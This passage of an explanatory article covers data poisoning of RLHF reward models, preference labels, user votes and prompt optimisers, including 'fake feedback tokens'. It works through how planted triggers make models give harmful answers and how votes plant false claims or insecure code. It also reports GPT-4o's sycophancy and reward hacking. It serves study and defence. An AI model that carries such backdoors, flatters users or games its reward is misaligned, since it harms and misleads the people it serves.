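# Data poisoning of reward models and fake feedback tokens in AI optimisation

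## What are reward models, prompt optimisers and data poisoning?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data that developers use to train or tune an AI system. One form targets feedback, meaning the ratings, comparisons and scores that record which of a system's answers were good. Feedback shapes much of a chatbot's manner, because nobody can write a formula for tact or clarity, but most people can pick the better of two answers. An attacker who forges a small part of the feedback may be able to change how the finished system behaves. In a newer variant, the attacker needs no access to the feedback and instead types text that looks like a score into an ordinary query. The software that tunes the system then processes this text as a real score.

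Suppose a company collects 10,000 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of its cooking assistant's recipes, then tunes the assistant to produce more of what users liked. A spice merchant forges 200 of those ratings, giving a thumbs-up to recipes that contain smoked paprika and a thumbs-down to similar recipes that don't. Honest users rate recipes on how well the dish turned out, so their ratings for and against paprika roughly cancel out. The forged ratings are 2% of the total but provide almost all of the consistent evidence about paprika. After tuning, the assistant adds paprika to dishes that don't need it. In real systems, there are several steps between a rating and a changed answer, and each step can weaken or strengthen the effect of the forgery.

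### From ratings to a reward model

The best-known way to tune a model using human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models in 2022 and then for ChatGPT. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) divides RLHF into four stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference collection, reward model training, and optimisation.

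Developers start from a base model, which has learned only to continue text. It may well reply to a question with more questions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example conversations until it answers questions instead. InstructGPT's supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the model.

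Developers then collect preference pairs. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. The preferred answer can still be wrong, as Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, because the person only compares it with the other answer. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers at a time. Each ranking produced between six and 36 pairs, so a single dishonest ranking could have put as many as 36 corrupt pairs into the data. Developers can also build pairs from votes that people cast for other reasons. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, for example, takes its labels from upvotes and downvotes on Reddit. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) poisoned this dataset and one other in their experiments for *Best-of-Venom*.

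The third stage turns the pairs into a reward model, which reads a prompt with an answer and puts out a single number. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer that gives a score where the old one gave words. Its training rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a judge prefers A is

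P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50%, and only the gap between the scores matters: adding ten points to both changes nothing. For each pair, training tries to make the loss small, and the loss is

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

Suppose the reward model gives a plain tomato soup 2 points and the same soup with paprika 1 point. The gap of 1 point corresponds to a probability of 0.73 that a judge prefers the plain soup. If the label marks the plain soup as the winner, the loss is 0.31. If somebody has flipped the label, the loss is 1.31. Training depends on the slope of this loss, which equals one minus the probability that the model gave to the marked winner. The slope is 0.27 for the honest label and 0.73 for the flipped one, so a label that contradicts the model's estimate here affects the scores almost three times as strongly as a label that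 confirms it.

That sounds alarming, but flipped labels still have to win a vote. Suppose 100 labels compare these two soups, 95 of them honest and five flipped. The loss is smallest where σ(gap) = 0.95, which is a gap of 2.9 points in favour of the plain soup. The forgeries have narrowed the gap and have not come close to reversing it. To reverse it they would need more than half of the labels. An attacker thus gains little by scattering flips over the whole dataset, and may gain a lot by concentrating them on some feature that honest labels rarely touch, where a handful can be the majority. (A real reward model carries lessons over from one pair to another, so the arithmetic is only a guide.)

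### Optimising against the score

In the fourth stage the language model answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores every answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The people who supplied the preferences have no further say at this point. InstructGPT's developers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and for a prompt x and an answer y their algorithm tried to maximise the average of

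r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before this stage began, and β sets the price of drifting away from that starting point. Averaged over many answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. With β at 0.5, an answer that has become twenty times more probable costs about 1.5 points of reward. (One version of InstructGPT also had a third term, which rewarded the prediction of ordinary text and kept the model from losing other skills.)

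*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the ideal solution to this trade-off, which multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the merchant's forgeries have raised the score of paprika recipes by one point. With β at 0.5, the odds of a paprika recipe against a plain one rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Training only approaches this optimum in practice, but the formula shows that the penalty limits how far the model moves without affecting the direction, so forged reward has the same effect as honest reward.

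The starting model also limits what an attacker can do. If it would never write a particular answer, that answer's probability starts at zero, and no score can raise it. This limit is weaker when developers use the preferred answers both to train the reward model and for supervised fine-tuning. Baumgärtner and colleagues did this in their experiments, so the poisoned data affected the starting model as well as the score.

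A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which means sampling N answers to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Some developers do this when a user asks a question and show only the selected answer. Others use the selected answers as new training data. Baumgärtner and colleagues did the latter, with 32 answers per prompt and three rounds, each starting from the model produced by the previous one. This kind of selection can quickly magnify a small tendency. If one draft recipe in twenty contains paprika, and a poisoned reward model always ranks those drafts first, then the best of 32 drafts will contain paprika 81% of the time (1 − 0.95³²). No real reward model is that consistent, so 81% is a ceiling for this example, but even a fairly reliable bias would raise the share far above the original 5%.

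Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed that developers can train the language model on the preference pairs with a simple loss and no reinforcement learning. A flipped label therefore affects the language model directly.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes the reward from a program, such as one that compares an answer with the known solution to a mathematics problem. Because RLVR doesn't use human opinions, an attacker would have to corrupt the program or the reference solutions.

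Developers of leading models now combine these methods over many rounds, and Lambert treats RLHF as one part of a larger process. Developers still usually rely on preference data for qualities that a program cannot check, often including the safety of an answer.

### Optimising a prompt instead of the weights

Unlike the training methods above, which all change a model's weights, a prompt optimiser rewrites only the system prompt, the standing instructions that developers place before every conversation. A language model does the rewriting, and it can be the same one that answers users.

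Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, ran such an optimiser, mostly with a tool called TextGrad. In each step, the assistant answers ten queries under the current system prompt. A scorer, by default a reward model for helpfulness, gives each answer a number. The optimiser then receives the queries, answers and scores as text, with an instruction to make the assistant more helpful, and writes a new system prompt for the next ten queries. Zhao and colleagues ran this for 50 steps, with GPT-4.1 as both the assistant and the optimiser.

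A reward model needs many pairs before its scores shift, because each pair moves the weights only slightly. A prompt optimiser, by contrast, reads ten examples and guesses the reason for their scores. If the three recipes with paprika scored 9 and the seven without it scored 5, the optimiser may add a line recommending paprika to the system prompt. That line then applies to every user, so one bad batch could affect them all. Developers can read a system prompt because it is ordinary prose, whereas nobody can read several billion weights, but it is less certain that they would see what caused the change. Zhao and colleagues note that a company may hide customers' queries from its own staff for privacy and look only at the overall results.

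An attacker can manipulate the cycle through either the queries or the scores. The optimiser receives both in the same stream of text, where only wording and layout distinguish the scorer's numbers from numbers a user typed.

### What counts as poisoning

Rando and Tramèr describe poisoning as an attack that modifies a model's training data. Prompt optimisation involves no training in the strict sense, so here the term covers any deliberate corruption of the data that developers use to train or optimise a system.

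Attackers usually corrupt preference pairs in one of two ways. In a label flip, the attacker, who may be an annotator, leaves both answers unchanged and swaps the label showing which is better. With injected pairs, the attacker adds new entries to the dataset and can also choose the text of the answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues injected pairs in which the preferred answer portrayed a particular company or group positively or, in other runs, negatively. They had a language model write those answers to closely resemble the originals, which made them hard to detect when cleaning the data.

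The merchant's forgeries affect every recipe, so somebody at the company will eventually notice the paprika. A more careful attacker makes the behaviour depend on a trigger, which is a word, phrase or other feature of the input. The assistant might then recommend paprika only to users who mention a picnic. Behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and that stays hidden until a trigger appears is called a backdoor. The attacker in Rando and Tramèr's study is an annotator who adds a secret word to prompts that ask for something harmful, then marks the more harmful answer as the better one. Even when the attacker had altered 10% of the training data, the resulting reward models ranked ordinary test pairs as accurately as models trained on clean data, so a developer who tested them without knowing the trigger would have no reason to suspect a backdoor.

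The size of an attack is usually given as a poisoning rate, the share of a dataset that the attacker has added or altered. In one of their set-ups, Baumgärtner and colleagues added 3,500 pairs to about 349,000, a rate of 1%. The same attack put 2,000 poisoned answers into the supervised fine-tuning set, which is far smaller because it holds one answer per prompt, so the rate there was 5.1%. Poisoning rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare without knowing which dataset each one refers to.

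The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs on which the system does what the attacker wants. For the cooking assistant, that would be the share of test requests that return a recipe with paprika. Some recipes would contain paprika even without an attack, so an ASR needs a baseline from before the attack or from a clean system. It also needs a judge, which is often another language model. Baumgärtner and colleagues used one to decide whether an answer was positive, negative or neutral about its subject. When they checked 480 of its verdicts by hand, 90.2% were right. That is accurate enough to detect a large effect, but not reliable enough to support claims about a difference of a few points.

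For prompt optimisers, Zhao and colleagues report ΔASR, the highest ASR at any step of the optimisation minus the ASR before it began:

ΔASR = max(ASR₁, …, ASR_N) − ASR₀.

ΔASR uses the maximum over the run because there is no fixed rule for when a developer will stop, and a developer could stop at the worst moment. This choice is defensible for a safety measure, but it means that ΔASR describes the worst prompt of the run, which may not be the last one or the one a company would deploy.

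### Noise, reward hacking and prompt injection

Preference labels contain many errors even without an attacker. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, a rate the InstructGPT paper calls "quite high" for such a difficult task. Even so, people preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a model with supervised fine-tuning alone in 73.4% of comparisons. Training can survive this much disagreement because ordinary disagreements don't consistently favour one kind of answer, so they largely average out. It is still vulnerable to an attacker with 1% of the data because a poisoner's labels all push the model towards the same behaviour.

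*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that random noise does little harm. In its model, the best achievable improvement over the starting model grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Bradley–Terry noise, in which labelling errors are most common when two answers are nearly equal in quality, changes only the constant factor. But the proof assumes that the labels are independent of one another once the true quality of the answers is fixed. A poisoner's labels break this assumption because they follow a plan. They may also be wrong precisely where one answer is clearly better, and the theorem does not cover such errors.

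Reward hacking is harder to tell apart from poisoning. A reward model only approximates what people want, so an optimiser that pushes hard enough on its score will find bad answers that score well, even though nobody planted the flaw. To measure the effect, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model, trained proxy reward models on its labels, and tracked both scores during optimisation. Aouad and colleagues summarise the result: the gold score first rises in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then stalls or falls past a certain point. The KL penalty gave less protection than one might hope. It let the optimiser reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence without measurably improving the gold score.

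Baumgärtner and colleagues themselves connect their attack to reward hacking. In their attack, an adversary deliberately plants the kind of shortcut that reward hacking exploits. Optimisation magnifies the shortcut whether it was planted or arose by accident. A company that finds paprika in all of its recipes could not tell from the recipes alone whether a merchant or a flaw in its own reward model was responsible, and would have to check the ratings. A backdoor is different because it responds to a secret word, which an accidental flaw would not be expected to do.

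In prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in text that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows it as if it came from the user or the developer. The attacker does not need to tamper with training data. The damage usually ends with the conversation, while poisoning changes how the system later behaves for people who never saw the attacker's text.

Zhao and colleagues devised fake feedback tokens, a data poisoning attack based on prompt injection. The attacker puts a made-up score inside a query. The optimiser receives the query and the real score in one text, so it may treat the made-up score as genuine and revise the system prompt to earn similar scores. The inserted text doesn't need to give an order, as it does in prompt injection, but only to look like a real score. The attacker needs no access to the reward model, just the ability to send in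 queries that end up in the optimiser's batch.

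## Who can tamper with the feedback, and has anyone done it?

An attacker can plant a fake feedback token just by sending a query. Corrupting genuine feedback requires a way to supply or alter judgements of answers before the developer trains on them. Paid annotators can do this, as can contributors to public preference datasets, users of a chatbot with rating buttons, and operators of outside services that score answers.

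The attacker in Rando and Tramèr's study is a dishonest annotator. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes another such attack, RankPoison, in which the annotator deliberately flips preference labels. Annotators control their own labels, and on some projects they also write the prompts. They can't alter the model's answers, their colleagues' labels or the training method. About 40 contractors ranked answers for InstructGPT, so if they had split the work equally, each would have done 2.5% of it, more than the 1% of pairs that Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned. The least certain assumption is that nobody would catch the bad labels. A developer who shows the same pair to several annotators can look for one who keeps disagreeing with the rest, but honest annotators disagree so often that a few dishonest labels would not stand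 out.

A contributor to a public dataset writes the prompt, both answers and the label, so they control more of the content than an annotator does. But they can't decide who downloads the dataset or what other data downloaders mix with it. The developer of a widely used assistant probably wouldn't train on such data without filtering it. If a developer does use it, the effect can vary a lot. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), preference data with 10% poisoned pairs produced the attacker's behaviour in 30% of tests on a Pythia model and 7% on a Qwen model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), advises publishers of web-scale training data to release cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that let a downloader check whether anyone has swapped or edited a file since its release. Hashes don't reveal entries that were already corrupt when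 the file was released.

Ordinary users choose their prompts and votes, but the model writes the answers. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning treats "query access", the ability to send prompts, as the basis for prompt injection and for stealing information from a model. It treats control over training data, which data poisoning requires, as a separate capability. A company that trains on ratings blurs this division by giving every user a little control over its training data. An attacker may not get enough votes counted, however, because the company may ignore ratings altogether or count only a few from each account.

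The operator of a scoring service could raise or lower the score of any answer, for every customer at once, or only when a trigger appears. NIST lists "data collection and scoring" among the new dependencies that AI adds to the software supply chain. The operator would not choose the prompts or write the answers, and couldn't change any other rewards that a customer combines with the score. A supplier of reference answers for RLVR would be in a similar position. This attack depends on developers training on an outside score without comparing it with one of their own, and it is far from certain that they do.

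### One user's votes

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested how much an attacker could do with only prompts and votes. Users can vote only on what the model writes, and a model is unlikely to claim unprompted that a made-up animal called a wag lives in African jungles. The attacker therefore puts an ordinary statement and a false one into the prompt and asks the model to pick one at random. The attacker votes the response up if it contains the false statement and down if it contains the ordinary one.

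A simplified calculation shows why the choice should be random. Let p be the probability that the model picks the false statement. The attacker can reward that statement only when it appears, which happens with probability p. The push from the upvote is then roughly proportional to 1 − p, since an answer that is already almost certain has little room to become more likely. On average, each prompt gives a push proportional to

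p(1 − p),

which is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. Real models came fairly close to an even split. GPT-5 produced the false statement 43% of the time, Qwen 2.5-7B 47% and Zephyr-7B 68%. The team used GPT-5 only for this check and did the retraining on the two small open models.

For the main results, they tuned Zephyr-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, using Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO). KTO trains a language model on single upvotes and downvotes instead of comparisons between pairs of answers and, like DPO, uses no separate reward model. The standard training set held 2,000 rated answers. The attacker accounted for 200 of these (10%), and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset.

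In the stronger version of the attack, the attacker's prompt ended with a question that other people might ask, such as what a wag is. The researchers then tested the model on similar questions without the instruction to choose at random. Some tests offered the model an ordinary answer and a false one, while others let it write its own. The table gives the share of tests in which the model chose or wrote what the attacker wanted.

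| Planted behaviour | Choice between two answers | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Treating an invented animal as real | 5% before, 65% after | Model went back to its original answers |
| Repeating false financial news | 34% before, 81% after | Model went back to its original answers |
| Writing insecure code | 53% after | 60% after |

The results for facts and news look much less alarming in the right-hand column, which is closer to how people use a chatbot. On open questions, the model did not adopt the planted claims even when the team raised the training set to 5,000 examples and the poisoned share to 40%. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, the model gave poisoned answers 16% of the time, but half of the examples were poisoned, and an ordinary user would be unlikely to supply that much of the feedback.

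The insecure-code attack did carry over to open requests. It taught the model to switch off the check that confirms a website's identity, which leaves a program open to eavesdropping. The 53% in the two-way test is about what guessing would give, so the 60% figure for freely written programs is more informative. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a model's existing tendency than to make it assert something that contradicts what it has already learned.

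The attacker's limited access also weakened the attack considerably. When the researchers put false statements directly into the training data as approved answers, the model repeated them in 93% of its open answers. When DPO replaced KTO, the ordinary user's attack reached only 11% on the two-way questions, measured against the untuned model, and 5% on open ones. These effects are several times smaller than the 65% in the table, although Hillel and colleagues call them "comparable" to those of KTO.

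Two findings do support the paper's warning. The false financial news still succeeded in 73% of two-way tests when the team mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, which suggests that honest votes on other subjects do little to cancel a planted claim. None of the attacks changed the model's score much on TinyMMLU, a short version of a broad knowledge exam, so a developer who relied on such scores would have seen nothing wrong.

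### How close is this to a deployed assistant?

In these experiments, a script assembled the prompts, answers and votes into a simulated log. No users voted, and the team did not attack a commercial product. For comparison, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of its Meta AI chatbot on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to an answer.

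Meta's training set was far larger, with one million examples, 100,000 of which had a heart. An attacker's 200 hearts would have made up 0.02% of that set, one-fiftieth of the share in the most diluted mixture that Hillel and colleagues tested. But ordinary users give a heart to only about one message in a thousand, so an attacker who gives one to every planted answer leaves as many hearts in 200 messages as ordinary users leave in about 200,000.

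Meta also put a reward model between the votes and the assistant, whereas KTO trains the language model directly on the answers that the attacker voted for. In Meta's system, the hearts train the reward model, which then helps to select new answers for training by best-of-N, with four answers per prompt. A false claim that the assistant would never make by itself won't be among those answers, so it can't be selected. Insecure code is a greater worry, because assistants sometimes write it unprompted. The false claim could still return, because Meta took the prompts for this stage from real conversations. These could include the attacker's own prompts, which could lead the assistant to repeat the claim.

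Meta combined the hearts, which had a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, with a helpfulness score weighted 0.7 and a safety score weighted 0.3, both from reward models trained on the judgements of expert annotators. An answer that pleased the attacker but was useless to everybody else would tend to get a low helpfulness score. The safety score penalises harmful content, but it might not penalise a false claim about the stock market. The hearts would not help here either, since Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

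Meta trained a reward model on users' heart reactions without major filtering. Users tend not to reward a refusal, even a proper one, so the model learned to mark down some valid refusals. Han and colleagues, who were not looking for planted votes, tried to filter out the examples responsible. This brought only a marginal improvement, and they decided to keep the examples and rely on the safety score.

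*LLM Hypnosis* is good evidence that votes alone can plant a behaviour in a small model that learns from them directly, but much weaker evidence that one person could teach a large assistant a false fact. Hillel and colleagues note that they cannot evaluate the safeguards commercial systems may have.

### Ratings that changed a chatbot without an attacker

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

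OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it added that the update had introduced an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

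OpenAI blamed the ratings only in part. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. According to the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. It also blamed its review process. It had no launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update after good results in trials with users, although some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Neither post mentions an attacker or an organised voting campaign.

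OpenAI changed several things at once and reported no run without the new signal, so it's impossible to tell from its account how much of the shift came from the ratings. Meta's experiment can isolate the effect because Han and colleagues trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight of the heart-based reward. They then gave each version at least one million prompts from real users. The middle version received 9.7% more hearts than the version that ignored them, and the most strongly optimised version received 28% more. That version's tone also became more cheerful, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

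The strongly optimised version also said "bye" almost four times as often, in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%, and sometimes tried to end conversations before the user had finished. Users often leave a heart when a chat ends pleasantly. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, and optimisation amplified this difference.

An attacker could try to imitate that pattern. Suppose a neutral word appears in 0.72% of the messages in Meta's training set, and so in about 720 of the 100,000 messages with hearts. Forging hearts on roughly 720 more messages with that word would make it look about as popular as "bye", and those messages would be less than 0.1% of the whole set. The calculation is rough, because the reward model also responds to the warm tone of a farewell, not just to one word, and Meta might have noticed so many hearts from one source. But it suggests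 that an attacker with a narrow aim would need far fewer votes than one might expect from the size of the dataset.

### Real attacks, breaches and threats

NIST calls poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. Its taxonomy still lists three cases. In 2016, Twitter users took less than a day to corrupt Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Somebody also submitted many near-copies of a ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malicious software, and caused it to misclassify that ransomware family.

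All three systems kept learning from new material after their release, and the attackers relied on this. Some language models now learn in a similar way. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, says it turns billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from user interactions into reward signals and can produce a new version of its model every five hours. But the attackers in NIST's three cases did not corrupt preference labels or ratings for a language model. NIST does warn in its taxonomy that attackers could poison RLHF, which may draw on large numbers of people by design, but it cites research rather than an incident.

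Hackers have broken into Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to help produce training data for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the company confirmed a breach linked to malicious code that hackers had inserted into LiteLLM, a widely used software library. An extortion group called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

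The Next Web uses "poisoned" to describe the altered software library, not training data. The main concern was theft of personal data and of information about how leading companies train their models. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, also describes exposed data. Social Media Today says the hack may have compromised the data's integrity, but none of these accounts reports that anybody changed a label. An intruder who could edit a supplier's files would be more dangerous than a single annotator, but intruders can copy data without being able to edit it, and copies are enough for extortion.

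Some activists openly want to poison AI systems. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes people who publish misleading text and altered images in the hope that future models will learn from them. They target the material developers collect from the web, not ratings or preference labels. TechRadar notes that developers filter and review this material before training.

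Neither NIST's list nor this press coverage contains a confirmed case of someone poisoning the human feedback used to train a deployed language model. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a company might not disclose an attack it discovered, or might mistake one for reward hacking and so not report it.

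## How does a secret trigger pass from preference labels into the trained model?

Researchers have no confirmed case to examine, so they study triggers by planting their own. For a trigger to work in RLHF, the reward model must first learn from corrupt labels to score harmful answers higher when the trigger appears, and the language model must then learn from those scores to write such answers. In experiments, the first step has been surprisingly easy and the second much harder.

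### How ten pairs can outweigh 990

Suppose a developer has 1,000 preference pairs, each with a risky request, a safe answer and a harmful answer. Ten of the requests end with a secret word, and eight of those ten labels favour the harmful answer. In the other 990 pairs, the request doesn't contain the word, and annotators preferred the safe answer 90% of the time.

A very simple reward model could have two adjustable numbers. One, w, is the bonus for a safe answer. The other, v, is a change to that bonus when the request contains the secret word. The safe answer then leads the harmful one by w points on an ordinary request and by w + v points on a triggered one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the loss is smallest when the predicted probabilities match the shares in the data:

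σ(w) = 0.9, so w = log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20

σ(w + v) = 0.2, so w + v = log(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39

The negative number means the harmful answer now scores higher. The 990 clean pairs cannot prevent this, because v plays no part in their scores. Adding another 99,000 clean pairs would cut the poisoned share to 0.01% but leave the triggered gap at −1.39. Without the secret word, the model would have had a single bonus for all 1,000 pairs, and the eight bad labels would only have helped to lower it from 2.20 to 2.12.

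In theory, the language model should then acquire the backdoor too. Suppose it initially gives harmful answers to 10% of risky requests, and the drift penalty β is 0.5 as before. In the ideal solution, the harmful answer's 1.39-point lead on triggered requests multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by 16, which raises the share of harmful answers from 10% to 64%. On risky requests without the trigger, the safe answer's 2.20-point lead divides the odds by 81, and the share falls to about 0.1%.

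The attack is harder in real training. The reward model does not start with a weight for the secret word, so it has to learn the pattern from the text in a limited amount of training. The language model has to approach the ideal by trial and error, using answers it writes itself.

### A first demonstration on film reviews

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023) described in *BadGPT* what they called the first backdoor attack on this kind of reinforcement learning. They used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with a small reward model built on DistilBERT and 50,000 film reviews from IMDB. The tuned model's task was to classify each review as positive or negative, and a secret word in the prompt was supposed to make it give the wrong answer.

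With a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack succeeded on 97.23% of triggered inputs to the reward model and carried over fully to the tuned language model, where it succeeded on 98.37%. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell only from 93.76% to 92.64%.

Shi and colleagues imagine an attacker with complete control over training, who builds a model, plants the backdoor and offers the result to the public as a substitute for ChatGPT. This attacker can put the secret word into as many training prompts as they like. The task also makes learning easy, because there are only two possible answers and the language model will sometimes give the wrong one by chance, which the poisoned reward model can then reinforce. *BadGPT* established that a trigger can pass through both stages, but it provides little evidence about what an outsider could achieve.

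### Poisoning the reward model

Rando and Tramèr gave their attacker far less power but a more ambitious aim. The attacker is a dishonest annotator who wants the secret word to make the model give harmful answers to any request, even on subjects the poisoned data never covered.

To simulate the malicious annotator, Rando and Tramèr edited a public dataset from Anthropic. It contains about 42,500 conversations in which annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful behaviour, then marked the less harmful of two answers. In a chosen share of these, the researchers added the secret word to the end of the prompt and swapped the labels. They used Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B). After supervised fine-tuning, they turned copies of the models into reward models and tested these on about 2,200 pairs of answers, with and without the secret word.

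They also varied which conversations they poisoned. In most runs they chose at random. An "oracle" attacker chose the pairs whose two answers differed most in harm, according to a clean reward model, and a third attacker poisoned only conversations on one topic, such as murder. The table shows how often the reward model scored the safer answer higher when the secret word was present.

| Poisoning rate | 7B, random | 13B, random | 7B, oracle | 7B, single topic |
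|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 76.3% | – | – |
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% | 49.1% | 54.4% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 43.7% | 36.3% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.5% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| 4% | 30.4% | 31.4% | 29.1% | 28.2% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.7% | 28.1% | 29.2% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 28.4% | 26.9% | – |

(One passage of the paper gives the lowest rate as 0.05%. This is a misprint, since the 212 conversations it mentions are 0.5% of the dataset.)

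The attacker wants the secret word to push the reward model's accuracy below 50%, the score it would get if the word merely confused it. Without the word, the 7B models ranked about 74% of pairs correctly at every poisoning rate, so reversing every ranking would give a score of about 26%. With the word, the 7B model scored 28.2% at 5% poisoning, an almost complete reversal. At 0.5% poisoning it scored 42.5%, as it would if it had reversed about two-thirds of its rankings at random.

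As in the two-number example, tens of thousands of clean pairs did little to protect the model's behaviour when the trigger was present. But the real reward model learned the exception gradually and needed far more than ten poisoned pairs. As the poisoning rate rose, it reversed its preferences by wider margins. The further ahead the safe answer scored without the secret word, the further ahead the harmful answer tended to score with it. This suggests that the model had learned to reverse how it scored harm, rather than to score triggered answers erratically.

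Rando and Tramèr found similar trends with six other secret words, including one that was a single token long. The oracle attacker had no consistent advantage over one who chose at random, and did worse at 0.5%. The larger model was not clearly better protected either. *PoisonBench* (2024), which tested preference poisoning on 21 models, found that more parameters do not in themselves make a model more resistant.

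### Why the language model was harder to poison

Rando and Tramèr then used the poisoned 7B reward models to train both sizes of language model with PPO. The training prompts came from the same dataset, so the secret word was still in the poisoned ones. To test each model, they gave it 224 prompts with and without the secret word and scored the answers with a clean reward model. They removed the secret word before scoring so that any difference in score came from the answers alone.

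In the main experiments, which used a single pass through the prompts, the backdoor appeared in both model sizes only when the poisoning rate reached 5%, and it was stronger at 10%. One sample question was about running over a person who is blocking a car. With the secret word added, the 13B model's answer deflected the question at 4% poisoning but endorsed the idea at 5%. Changing the language model's behaviour therefore took ten times the poisoning rate that badly damaged the reward model.

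The attacker has less influence during PPO than during reward model training. In PPO, the attack consists only of prompts containing the secret word and a reward model that scores harmful answers to those prompts more highly. The higher scores have no effect until the language model writes such an answer.

Suppose the language model would answer 2% of triggered prompts harmfully before PPO begins, and that it answers each prompt once. At a poisoning rate of 1%, there are about 425 triggered prompts and so only eight or nine harmful answers to reinforce. At 5%, there are about 2,130 triggered prompts and more than 40 such answers. Training on roughly 40,000 ordinary prompts also reinforces refusal, which probably carries over to triggered prompts and makes harmful answers even rarer. If a few harmful answers receive high scores early on, such answers become more frequent and PPO has more of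 them to reinforce. This would explain why the backdoor appeared so suddenly at 5%, although the reward model trained at 4% was nearly as corrupt. Best-of-N might make the attack easier by giving a rare harmful answer more chances to appear.

Rando and Tramèr suggest that more poisoned data helped the attack because it made the reward model more confident and put more prompts containing the trigger into PPO, where the language model could learn that harmful answers received high rewards.

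The single-topic attack supports the second reason. At a poisoning rate of 3%, the backdoor survived PPO when all the poisoned conversations were about murder, but the secret word had only a limited effect on other harmful subjects. This was because the language model had been trained with the secret word only in prompts about murder. The reward model had also learned from poisoned conversations on one topic, but its accuracy on the general test set, which mixed subjects, was only 30.2% when the secret word was present, so it would have rewarded harmful answers on many subjects.

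A second pass through the prompts also let the backdoor survive at a 3% poisoning rate, though it was weaker than the one produced by a single pass at 5%. The two passes included about 2,550 triggered prompts, compared with 2,130 in the single pass. Rando and Tramèr conclude that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of triggered prompts used to train the language model. Their comparison does not quite establish this, because the reward models differed too. The reward model trained at 3% was right on 38.2% of triggered pairs, compared with 28.2% for the one trained at 5%, so the weaker backdoor could have come from a reward model that had learned the trigger less well.

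### Why supervised fine-tuning did not spread the backdoor

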